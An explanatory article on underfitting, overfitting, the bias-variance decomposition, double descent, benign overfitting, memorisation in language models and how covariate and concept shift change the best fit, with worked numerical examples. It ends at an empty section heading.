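# Underfitting, overfitting and performance on data unlike the training data

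## What do underfitting, overfitting and distribution shift mean?

A supervised machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers so that the function reproduces a collection of examples, each of which pairs an input (such as a photograph) with its correct label (such as the kind of bird in it). The model underfits if it misses regularities in the examples, and overfits if it reproduces chance features of those particular examples. Distribution shift is a separate problem in which the data the model is used on come from a different source than the training data, or from the same source after it has changed. The classical theory of underfitting and overfitting assumes no such shift, so its guidance on how closely to fit the training data is not guaranteed to hold when one occurs.

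### Reading the fit from the errors

Developers usually divide their labelled data into three parts. They fit the parameters on the training set and use the validation set to choose everything else, such as the number of layers or the length of training. They use the test set only at the end, to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new examples. *Deep Learning with Python* explains that a separate test set is needed because a little information about the validation data leaks into the model whenever a developer changes a setting in response to the validation score, and after many rounds that score is too optimistic.

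Developers want a low generalisation error, which is the expected loss (the numerical penalty for a wrong prediction) on a fresh example from the distribution that produced the training data. Nobody can compute it exactly, because the distribution is unknown. Training error, the average loss over the examples used for fitting, is a poor substitute. For example, a polynomial of degree *d* has *d* + 1 coefficients, and with enough of them the curve passes through every training point, noise included, which is called interpolation. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* compare polynomials of several degrees on the same data. Training error falls steadily as the degree rises, but the fifth-degree curve has the lowest validation error. The quadratic underfits, and the ninth-degree curve clearly overfits.

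Capacity is the range of functions that a model can fit. Researchers often vary it by changing the number of parameters, which is convenient but only a rough measure. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning explains that the range of values the parameters can take also matters, because a model whose weights must stay small is less flexible than the same model without that limit.

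Learning curves plot training and validation loss against the number of passes through the training data (epochs). High loss on both sets with a small gap between them suggests underfitting, while a training loss well below the validation loss is a sign of overfitting. Deep Learning with Python trains three models on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The smallest, a single layer, reaches a validation loss of 0.26 and stays there, without clearly overfitting, because it lacks the capacity. A network with two intermediate layers of 128 units improves for about eight epochs before its validation loss starts to rise. With three layers of 2,048 units, validation loss starts to rise almost immediately. In another demonstration, the book shuffles the labels so that they are unrelated to the images. Training loss still falls, but validation loss does not improve.

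The goal is a low held-out error, so a gap between the training and held-out curves is not a problem in itself. The best deep-learning models often do far better on their training data than on held-out data.

Regularisation is any constraint in training that favours some solutions over others. A common form is the ℓ2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the training loss and so favours small weights. Another is early stopping, which ends training before the model has fully fitted the training data, usually when validation error stops falling.

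### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, gave neural-network researchers the classic account of why the best fit lies between the extremes. Take a single input *x*. Labels can be noisy, so let $\mu(x)$ be the average label for that input. Now imagine drawing many training sets *D* of the same size from the same source and training a model on each. Call one model's prediction $f(x;D)$ and the average of all their predictions $\bar f(x)$. The expected squared error at *x* then splits into three parts:

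$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x;D))^2\big]=\underbrace{(\bar f(x)-\mu(x))^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(f(x;D)-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu(x))^2\big]}_{\text{noise}}$$

Bias is the error of the average prediction. Variance is how much predictions change from one training set to another. The noise term comes from the data, so no model can reduce it. The split follows from adding and subtracting $\bar f(x)$ inside the square and expanding. The cross term vanishes because the predictions' deviations from their average have a mean of zero.

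Suppose the true value is 10, and two equally likely training sets lead to predictions of 12 and 14. The average prediction is 13, so the squared bias is 9. Each prediction is 1 away from 13, so the variance is 1. The squared bias and variance add up to 10, which equals the average of the two squared errors, 4 and 16.

Geman and colleagues described two extremes. A curve drawn through every data point has no bias at those points, but all the noise in the labels becomes variance. A function fixed before any data arrive has no variance but probably has a large bias. They recommended a compromise between the observed data and a prior expectation, such as that the true curve is smooth.

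They also measured both terms. In one experiment, they trained small networks to separate two classes of points divided by a wavy line, using 100 independent training sets of 100 points each. Adding hidden units (the internal elements that give a network its flexibility) reduced bias and increased variance. A network with 15 hidden units did best when the boundary was clean, but one with a single hidden unit did best when they blurred the boundary at random. So "the middle" moves towards simpler models as the data get noisier.

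Training time affects bias and variance much as network size does. To create a harder task, the same researchers flipped each pixel in images of handwritten digits with probability 0.2. A network with only four hidden units had its lowest total error after about 100 training steps. After that, its fit to the training data kept improving while its total error rose. Bias fell and variance rose throughout training, so stopping early leaves more bias but less variance.

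As a model's capacity grows, its bias falls and its variance rises, so its error follows a U-shaped curve. The classical advice is to pick the capacity at the bottom of the U, using held-out data to find it. When data are scarce, cross-validation leaves out one example or one block of examples, trains on the rest, tests on what was left out, and repeats until every example has been left out once. Universities still teach this. *Generalization* (Gardos, 2026), a set of slides for a Boston University course, calls the best polynomial degree the "sweet spot". The U-shaped curve is incomplete for very large models, whose error can fall a second time. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) explains this second fall by a variance that rises and then shrinks.

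### Two gaps between training and deployment

All of this assumes that the training and test examples come from the same distribution. In Geman and colleagues' account, the training examples come from some distribution *P*, and the model has to predict further examples from *P*. Yang and colleagues likewise average bias and variance over test points from the training distribution. Ordinary validation makes the same assumption, because developers usually split off the validation set at random from the same pool as the training data. The bottom of the U-shaped error curve they find is therefore the bottom for *P*. Dive into Deep Learning states that once the distribution may change between training and testing, nothing follows about generalisation without some further assumption.

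Data drawn from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID). Data drawn from a distribution that differs from it are out-of-distribution (OOD). The error of a deployed model on OOD data is then a sum:

OOD error = training error + (ID error − training error) + (OOD error − ID error)

The difference between ID error and training error is the generalisation gap. Overfitting enlarges this gap, and more data from the same source normally shrink it. The difference between OOD error and ID error can persist however large the training set grows, because more samples from the old distribution may include few examples like those in the new one. This difference can also be negative if the new data are easier.

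It takes some care to work out why accuracy drops on new data. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Random sampling could explain only about one point of this in a test set of 10,000 images. Years of tuning against the same test images might have inflated the old scores, but then the newest models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most accuracy, and they lost less than older ones. The remaining explanation was a difference between the two distributions, and the new images were indeed slightly harder. I find this elimination convincing. The result is a warning that accuracy can fall by more than ten points even between two datasets that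 were supposed to be the same.

### The kinds of shift

A data distribution covers inputs and labels jointly and factors as $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$, where $P(x)$ is how often each input occurs and $P(y\mid x)$ is how likely each label is for a given input. Either factor can change. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) showed that the total shift, measured in bits, equals the sum of the shift in $P(x)$ and the shift in $P(y\mid x)$.

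**Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not, so a function that labeled every possible image correctly would still be correct.

**A changed relation between input and label**, often called concept shift or concept drift, is worse. Federici and colleagues describe a model that predicts cholesterol from blood pressure, trained on people selected because they complained of chest pain. In the general population, it overestimates cholesterol at any given blood pressure. The researchers proved that under such a shift no model can have zero error on both distributions, and that a sufficiently flexible model fitted to the training data must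 make errors on the test data. Balancing bias and variance better cannot fix this, because the relation the model learns from the training data does not hold in the test data.

When **subgroup proportions change**, each subgroup keeps the same distribution but makes up a different share of the data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), who introduced *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, write the training distribution as a weighted mixture, $\sum_d q_d P_d$, where $P_d$ is the distribution of subgroup *d*. The test distribution has the same components with different weights. In one of their datasets, the task is to identify the type of land use in satellite images from several world regions, with far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. Their example model was right on 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, though the test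 images are also several years newer than the training images, so time plays a part as well. An average would hide most of that difference, so researchers report worst-group error, the highest error over a set of named subgroups. When a test group is missing from training, as with tumour slides from a new hospital, Koh and colleagues treat this as a separate problem called domain generalisation.

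**A spurious correlation breaks** when a feature that predicted the label in the training data no longer does so reliably. Such a feature is called spurious, while a core feature has a relation to the label that holds across distributions. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) gives a common example. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier that relies on the background fails on a cow in the desert.

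Textbooks sometimes use "spurious correlation" for chance associations in the training sample, which cause ordinary overfitting. For example, Deep Learning with Python appends 784 columns of random noise to the 784 pixel values of each MNIST digit, and the model loses about one percentage point of validation accuracy because it learns chance associations between noise and label. These associations would vanish in a larger sample, and a validation set exposes them. The link between cows and grass, however, is a real property of the training distribution. It would remain no matter how much ID data was added, and using it would improve a model's accuracy on ID validation data.

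The standard benchmark for this failure is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. A classifier that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of the training images.

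In the validation and test sets, birds of each type are split evenly between the two backgrounds, so the background-only classifier would be right half the time. This makes the validation set unusually helpful. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that in a typical application the validation set would be as skewed as the training set.

Waterbirds also shows that the kinds of shift can overlap. It is a shift in subgroup proportions, because the four combinations of bird and background occur at different rates in the training and test sets. It is also a covariate shift over whole images, because the bird determines the label in both sets. The relation between input and label changes only for a model that relies on the background.

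Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50, a common image network, on these data in the standard way. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 rare ones. Its average test accuracy, weighted to match the training proportions, was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 60.0%. Some of the error on this benchmark comes from wrong labels. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), three species labelled "waterbird" are really landbirds.

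## How do bias and variance move as a model grows?

Variance cannot simply keep rising with capacity, because large neural networks routinely fit all their training data and still have low test error, which requires low variance. For example, the network that Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned on Waterbirds fitted every training image and still had high average test accuracy. On the U-shaped curve of test error against capacity, that network would sit at the far right, where variance should dominate.

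### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured test error for models larger than those the textbook curve covers. Their simplest model was a two-layer network with a random, frozen first layer, so they trained only the last layer's weights. They fitted it to 10,000 MNIST digits and varied the number of random features the first layer produced.

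With few features, test error followed the usual U-shaped curve. It peaked at 10,000 features, the interpolation threshold, where the model had just enough weights to fit every training example exactly and could not classify new digits at all. Beyond that point, training error stayed at zero while test error fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum. The model did best in the limit of infinitely many features. Two-layer networks with every weight trained gave a similar curve, which Belkin and colleagues named double descent. The peak was already known, and Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989.

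A small example shows why error peaks at the threshold. Suppose the true label is $x_1+x_2$ and there are two training examples. The input (1, 1) is correctly labeled 2. The input (1, 0.9) should have the label 1.9, but a measurement error makes it 2.1. The only weights that fit both labels are (3, −1), although the true weights are (1, 1). An error of 0.2 in one label moves each weight by 2. For the new input (0, 1), whose true label is 1, the model predicts −1.

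Suppose the model gains a third feature that is unrelated to the label and happens to be 1 in the first example and −1 in the second. Infinitely many sets of weights now fit both labels. The set with the smallest ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) is about (1.08, 1.02, −0.10). It still fits the wrong label exactly, but the first two weights are nearly right because the third absorbs most of the error. For an input that starts (0, 1), the prediction is now 0.92 if the third feature is 1 and 1.12 if it is −1.

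In a linear model, gradient descent from zero weights converges to this smallest-norm solution without any explicit penalty. Researchers conjecture that deep networks have a similar preference, and this fits the experiments. Belkin and colleagues found that the norm of the weights peaked at the threshold and fell as they added features, because more features allow more exact fits, including some with smaller norms. When they fitted ten data points, the scaled norm was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve through the points was visibly smoother with 4,000.

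### The curve in exact numbers

Linear regression is simple enough for an exact formula, which Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived. The label depends on $D$ independent, normally distributed features plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The true weights are $\beta$, so $\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ is the strength of the signal. The model uses $p$ features picked at random, sees $n$ examples, and takes the smallest-norm solution once several fit. Features left out of the model act as extra noise, so the total noise it faces is $V_p=(1-p/D)\lVert\beta\rVert^2+\sigma^2$. The expected squared error on a new example is then

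$$\begin{cases}V_p\left(1+\dfrac{p}{n-p-1}\right) & p\le n-2\\[2ex] \dfrac{p-n}{D}\lVert\beta\rVert^2+V_p\left(1+\dfrac{n}{p-n-1}\right) & p\ge n+2\end{cases}$$

and it is infinite in between. One of their illustrations has 100 features, 40 examples, a signal strength of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. The formula gives these errors:

| Features used | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
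| 20 | 1.72 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
| 39 to 41 | infinite |
| 42 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

The factor in brackets amplifies the noise. It is 39 with 38 features, 41 with 42, and 1.7 with all 100. The extra term beyond the threshold is the error caused by preferring small weights. Forty examples cannot determine 100 weights, so the solution shrinks the signal, which adds 0.02 to the error with 42 features and 0.60 with 100. Error falls a second time because noise amplification drops faster than this term grows.

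This result depends on adding features in random order. If someone knows which features are most useful and adds those first, the lowest error comes at or before the threshold, as the classical theory predicts. Very large models have the greatest advantage when there are many weak features and no good way to choose among them. Belkin, Hsu and Xu also cite a result by Hastie and colleagues that choosing the best ℓ2 penalty removes the double-descent shape from linear regression.

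### Training time and more data

Deep networks can follow the same pattern. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained ResNet18 image classifiers of many widths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They first gave 15% of the training images wrong labels. Test error peaked where the networks were just large enough to fit the training set. With correct labels, the peak flattened into a plateau. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a peak remained even with correct labels.

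Nakkiran and colleagues proposed a measure called effective model complexity, which depends on training as well as model size. It is the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches nearly zero training error. Longer training raises it, so a large network's effective complexity can pass the number of training examples during a single run. The test error of such a network fell, rose around the time it had almost fitted the data, and fell again. A medium-sized network that could only just fit the data had a U-shaped test error curve over training time and did best with early stopping.

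More data can also hurt, because it moves the threshold towards larger models. A model that was well past the threshold may end up at it. In German-to-English translation, some transformers (the kind of network behind modern language models) did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000.

These experiments trained models for as long as possible, which developers often avoid. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent is not expected under early stopping. It also notes that double descent generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers.

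### Benign overfitting

In benign overfitting, a model interpolates its training data but still predicts well on new ID data. In the linear example above, the 100-feature model fits all of the label noise of 0.04, but this adds only about 0.03 to its error.

The blog post *Deep Double Descent* (2019), which accompanied Nakkiran and colleagues' paper of the same name, fits a degree-1,000 polynomial to noisy points by gradient descent. The curve passes through every point. It also stays close to the true function, unlike the curve of a polynomial with barely enough coefficients to fit the data.

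Wilson describes how a network that can fit completely random labels can still do well on real ones. Among the functions that fit the data, training favours simple ones, so the model becomes complicated only when simpler functions don't fit. He also reports an experiment with a Gaussian process, a classical statistical model with no neural network. As he and a colleague altered more of the labels in CIFAR-10, the Gaussian process still fitted the training data without error, and its test accuracy declined steadily rather than collapsing.

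In 2020, Bartlett and colleagues worked out when overfitting is benign in linear regression. Roughly, the signal must lie in a few directions in which the inputs vary strongly, and there must be very many directions of weak variation to absorb the noise. The test inputs must also vary only weakly in those many directions. Overfitting that is benign on in-distribution data can therefore do harm when the inputs change, as in the three-feature example, where an input of (0, 1, 20) again gets a prediction of −1.

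### Measuring the two terms separately

Test-error curves cannot show whether a change in error comes from bias or variance. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that error and bias can both fall while variance is still rising, so researchers have to measure bias and variance directly.

Estimating bias and variance takes several training sets, and a benchmark provides only one. Yang and colleagues split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 at random into two halves and trained a network on each. Half the squared distance between the two networks' outputs, averaged over test images, estimates the variance. Subtracting it from the total squared error leaves the squared bias. They did this for three random splits, so each point on their curves comes from six networks. When they compared estimates from two separate portions of the data, the bias differed by 0.6% and the variance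 by 3%.

The network was a ResNet34, a 34-layer image classifier. Its width, the number of filters (pattern detectors) in its first group of layers, ranged from 2 to 64, and the later groups had two, four and eight times as many. The usual width for this dataset is 16. As the networks widened, bias fell steadily, while variance rose, peaked and then fell. Total error fell throughout because the bias was much larger than the variance.

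The same two curves appeared with other network designs, with MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-100, and with a different loss function. The early evidence that variance keeps rising as networks grow came from Geman and colleagues, whose much smaller networks were probably too small to reach the point where variance starts to fall.

Total error is the sum of bias, which falls as the model grows, and variance, which rises and then falls, so its shape depends on their relative size. If bias dominates throughout, error falls steadily, which was the most common result. If bias dominates at small widths but variance then rises faster than bias falls for a while, error falls, rises and falls again, which is called double descent. If variance dominates, error rises to a single peak and then falls. Yang and colleagues saw this shape when they trained on only 10,000 images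 with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

Label noise determines the shape of the test error curve as a model grows. In experiments, replacing 10% or 20% of the training labels with random ones increased variance and produced double descent. This explains why other researchers had often needed to add wrong labels to see the effect. A developer with clean labels and a moderately large dataset may never see the peak in test error.

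Yang and colleagues also analysed a two-layer linear network with a random first layer and unlimited noise-free training data. With $d$ inputs, $p\le d$ hidden units and almost no regularisation, the squared bias is $(1-p/d)^2$ and the variance is $(p/d)(1-p/d)$, in units where the whole signal is 1. At $p=d/4$, the squared bias is 0.56 and the variance is 0.19. At $p=3d/4$, the variance is again 0.19, but the squared bias is 0.06.

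Variance peaks halfway, even though there are no noisy labels to overfit. It comes from the random first layer, which passes on a different part of the input each time it is drawn. Variance can therefore rise and fall with model size for reasons unrelated to the interpolation threshold.

Bias does not always fall steadily as a model grows, either. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and then generate new ones from pure noise. The paper combines a solvable theoretical model with experiments on small greyscale photographs of faces, using networks of 29,000 to 240 million parameters. Each training image appeared with a fixed number of noise patterns.

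The error started to rise when the parameter count was around the number of original images, and peaked when it was comparable to the much larger number of noisy copies. After the peak, variance fell while bias kept growing, and both levelled off at high values. This is because the function that best removes noise from the training images memorises them, and a larger model gets closer to that function and further from one that could produce new faces. Large models still gave the best results, as long as the training included a penalty on large weights (in the theory) or early stopping (in the experiments).

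### The same networks on corrupted images

Yang and colleagues then ran their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects. The networks had not trained on any of these images. Bias and variance were both larger than on clean images, but most of the added error was bias. Deeper networks had lower bias, higher variance and lower total error on the corrupted images, as they usually did on clean ones.

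High bias means that networks trained on different samples make similar mistakes, so averaging their predictions, which lowers variance, would recover only a small part of the lost accuracy. Choosing a shallower network to guard against overfitting would probably have made the model less robust to these corruptions. This is evidence against the idea that OOD error is a form of overfitting that a smaller model would fix.

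However, a model can fit the training distribution perfectly and still have a large bias on OOD data, so OOD bias is not the same as underfitting. For example, suppose a classifier trained on Waterbirds learns to look only at the background. It learns the same rule from every training set, so its variance is close to zero and nearly all its errors on the rare groups are bias. Extra capacity might let it learn the bird as well, but the training loss doesn't guarantee that.

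Yang and colleagues may also have overestimated bias. Their formula has no separate noise term, so error that no model could avoid counts as bias. For example, if an image is too blurred to show whether the animal is a cat or a dog, even a perfect classifier will sometimes be wrong.

Corruption is also only one kind of shift. Blurring a picture of a frog changes the image but not its correct label, so this is fairly pure covariate shift. The experiment cannot show what happens when a spurious feature stops predicting the label, when the relation between input and label changes, or when a rare subgroup becomes common.

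### Does the number of parameters measure complexity?

All of these curves depend on what the horizontal axis measures. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that, in the examples without neural networks, the second descent comes from a hidden change in what the axis measures. Belkin and colleagues' curve for decision trees shows this most clearly. A decision tree sorts inputs into "leaves" and predicts the average label in each leaf. Belkin and colleagues first enlarged a single tree until it fitted the data and more leaves could not help. They then kept adding parameters by averaging more and more full-sized trees.

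The second descent begins exactly where the experiment switches from adding leaves to adding trees. Curth and colleagues found that test error followed a U or levelled off when they varied only the number of leaves, but only fell when they varied just the number of trees. They could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

Linear regression has a similar switch. Once there are more features than the $n$ training examples, the smallest-norm solution is equivalent to compressing all the features into $n$ combinations and fitting one weight to each. Extra features then improve the combinations without adding fitted weights. Curth and colleagues produced several peaks in test error by alternating between the two ways of adding parameters, and they found second descents in models that never interpolate.

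They proposed counting effective parameters instead. Each of these models predicts a weighted sum of the training labels, $\hat f(x)=\sum_i s_i(x)\,y_i$. The effective number of parameters is $n$ times the average of $\sum_i s_i(x)^2$ over the inputs of interest. A model that averages the labels of the $k$ nearest training examples gives each a weight of $1/k$, so it has $n/k$ effective parameters. A model that copies the nearest example's label has $n$, the maximum for this kind of average. When they plotted test error against the effective number of parameters, the double-descent curves became U-shaped.

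Their study covers trees, boosting (which adds small trees in sequence) and linear regression. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) applied the measure to neural networks on CIFAR-10 and found that larger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions for unseen inputs.

Wilson argues more generally that a model's preferences among functions matter more than its size. In one demonstration he fitted polynomials to three kinds of data with varying numbers of examples. In every case, a 15th-degree polynomial with a penalty that grew with the power of $x$ did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial. He concludes that "trade-off" is a misnomer, because a flexible model with a preference for simple functions can have both low bias and low variance.

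He supports this with an old guarantee whose bound depends on how far the trained model can be compressed. For a loss between 0 and 1, a model that compresses to $C$ bits satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{expected error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose a network with millions of parameters compresses to 10,000 bits after training on 50,000 examples. With 95% confidence, its expected error is at most about 26 percentage points above its training error. The formula for this bound does not include the number of parameters. The bound applies only to error on new examples from the training distribution, not to OOD error.

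Researchers disagree on the best replacement for the parameter count. Wilson uses effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data determine. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) proposes it as an explanation of double descent. Curth and colleagues object that in linear regression, effective dimensionality does not fall once there are more features than examples, so it cannot explain the second descent there.

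These objections preserve the U-curve as a statement about effective complexity, but they do not change the measured errors. Developers choose a network's width and training time, and the wide networks in Yang and colleagues' experiments performed better regardless of how complexity is defined. A model with more parameters therefore need not have more variance. Curth and colleagues' measure of effective complexity also depends on the inputs, and it differs between training inputs and new ones. A model could therefore behave simply on familiar data and erratically on unfamiliar data, and a single parameter count would not show this.

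### Language models with more data than they can store

Large language models have billions of parameters, but their training data are larger still. To measure how much such a model can store, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of random tokens (the units of text a language model reads). Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so any improvement over guessing must be memorisation, and the number of bits memorised can be calculated from the model's loss.

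As the dataset grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the parameters' precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on real web text with duplicates removed. The models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. Test loss got worse as the size of the dataset approached that capacity, and dropped quickly once the data exceeded it. The researchers suggest that a model that can no longer store passages one by one has to learn patterns that several passages share.

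They mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one part in 2,000 of that data. It cannot interpolate its training data, so it is below the interpolation threshold. This may be another reason why double descent rarely appears in studies of language-model size. Fine-tuning the same model on a few thousand examples puts it above the threshold, because it could easily memorise them.

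A model can also generalise while it still has room to memorise its training data. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, with half of all possible problems held out. These networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so the figure of 3.6 does not apply in every setting. Some networks with far more capacity than they needed to memorise the training problems still learned the general rule without delay. Only larger ones showed "grokking", in which a network first memorises the training examples and generalises much later.

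Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and learning the rule. Memorisation time depended almost entirely on the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. By their fitted formula, random labels that fill half the capacity take about 3,100 passes through the data to memorise, and those that fill a tenth take about 37. Networks began to grok consistently at roughly the size where memorising became as fast as learning the rule. With the primes 197 and 199, which give larger datasets, no network size they tried led to grokking in all ten runs.

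## What happens to the balance when the inputs change?

Covariate shift would not harm a model that had learned the relation between input and label perfectly. But real models learn from limited data, so they predict well for some inputs and poorly for others, and a shift can make the poorly predicted inputs common. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) points out that training error is then a biased estimate of error on the target distribution, which is the distribution of data the model meets in use.

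### A worked example

Ridge regression, which is linear regression with an ℓ2 penalty, is simple enough to show exactly how a shift moves the balance between bias and variance. Suppose an electricity company predicts demand from temperature and humidity, which are uncorrelated in its records. Ridge regression then estimates each coefficient separately. For an input $x$ with mean zero, it picks the $b$ that minimises $\sum_j (y_j-bx_j)^2+\lambda b^2$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $v$ the variance of the input in training, $\beta$ its true coefficient and $\varepsilon_j$ the noise in label $j$, with variance $\sigma^2$. If the squared inputs sum to exactly $nv$, the solution is

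$$\hat b=\frac{nv\beta+\sum_j x_j\varepsilon_j}{nv+\lambda}$$

The noise averages out over many training sets, so the average estimate falls short of $\beta$ by $\lambda\beta/(nv+\lambda)$. This is the bias. The noise also makes the estimate vary, with variance $\sigma^2nv/(nv+\lambda)^2$. Adding the squared bias to the variance gives the expected squared error in the coefficient:

$$e(\lambda)=\frac{\lambda^2\beta^2+\sigma^2nv}{(nv+\lambda)^2}$$

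An error in a coefficient adds more to the prediction error when its input varies more. If input $i$ has variance $t_i$ in the target data, the excess error (the expected squared error beyond the label noise) is $\sum_i t_i\,e_i(\lambda)$. The training variances affect only the coefficient errors $e_i$, which are fixed once training ends, so a covariate shift changes only the weights $t_i$.

The company has 100 records with a noise variance of 1. Temperature has a training variance of 1 and a coefficient of 10. Humidity hardly changes in the home region, so its training variance is 0.01, and its coefficient is 0.5. The company then expands to the coast, where humidity varies as much as temperature, and to a desert, where temperature varies ten times as widely as at home.

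| Penalty λ | Temperature coefficient error | Humidity coefficient error | Home (variances 1 and 0.01) | Coast (1 and 1) | Desert (100 and 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.020 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.96 | 0.020 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.012 | 0.53 | 0.017 | 0.54 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.22 | 0.050 | 0.27 | 4.81 |
| 20 | 2.78 | 0.23 | 2.79 | 3.01 | 278 |

The best penalty is about 0.4 at home, about 2 on the coast and only about 0.02 in the desert. Raising it from about 0.4 to about 2 halves the error on the coast but triples the error at home.

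With a penalty of 0.4, variance makes up 0.52 of the model's 0.54 error on the coast, so the model overfits there. In the desert, the same model has too much bias, so it underfits. Whether a trained model is too flexible or too rigid therefore depends on where the company uses it. Regularising heavily as a precaution against shift doesn't solve this, because a penalty of 20 does worse than no penalty in all three regions.

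In the formula, each coefficient's error falls as the penalty increases to $\lambda=\sigma^2/\beta^2$ and rises after that, whatever the input variances. This turning point is 0.01 for temperature and 4 for humidity, so the best penalty for any target lies between these values.

If the two coefficients were the same size, the turning points would coincide and one penalty would be best in every region. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) proved this in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* for many inputs, correlated or not, when the coefficients are random with equal expected size. In that case, developers can tune the penalty on ordinary validation data and ignore the covariate shift. Patil and colleagues consider such coefficients generally unrealistic.

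Giving each input its own penalty would also remove the conflict. With a penalty of 0.01 on temperature and 4 on humidity, the error is 0.012 at home and 0.21 on the coast, lower than any single penalty achieves in either place. However, the right penalties depend on the true coefficients, which the company does not know. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) gives the best achievable worst-case error for any given pair of training and target distributions, using a broad class of estimators that includes least squares and ridge regression.

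Even unlimited data would not remove the effect of a penalty that grew along with the dataset. *TRACE* (2026) compares two ridge models, one fitted to the whole training distribution and the other to the whole target distribution, with the penalty added to the average loss. The models end up with different weights, although the true relation is the same in both distributions and there is no sampling error. Without the penalty, both would recover the true weights.

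### When the best penalty is negative

The best penalty is always positive in the electricity example, but it can be negative when there are more inputs than training examples. In that case, the smallest-norm solution shrinks the signal even when $\lambda$ is zero, as in the double-descent formula. If the target distribution gives more weight to inputs with large true coefficients, this shrinkage can add more error than the noise does. A negative penalty undoes some of the shrinkage, which lowers bias and raises variance.

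Patil and colleagues worked out when the best penalty is negative, in the limit of many inputs and many examples. Under covariate shift, it is never negative with fewer inputs than examples, but it can be with more inputs than examples. This is true even if all inputs vary equally in training, a case in which the best in-distribution penalty is never negative. If the relation between input and label changes as well, the best penalty can be negative even with fewer inputs than examples. For example, if the true coefficients double after training, any shrinkage makes the predictions worse.

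They also fitted ridge regression to predict the value of an MNIST digit from its pixels, then removed some digits from the test data. The best penalty was 1.03 with all the digits present, 0.48 without the 4s, zero without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. No linear function of the pixels gives the digit exactly, so removing digits also changes the best linear approximation, and the experiment is not a clean test of covariate shift.

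When the ℓ2 penalty is the one that minimizes error on the target distribution, more training data never increase that error, whatever the shift. This penalty therefore removes double descent under a shift as well as on in-distribution data. However, the guarantee requires knowing the error on the target distribution, and Patil and colleagues did not study how to choose the penalty from data.

### Adding parameters under a shift

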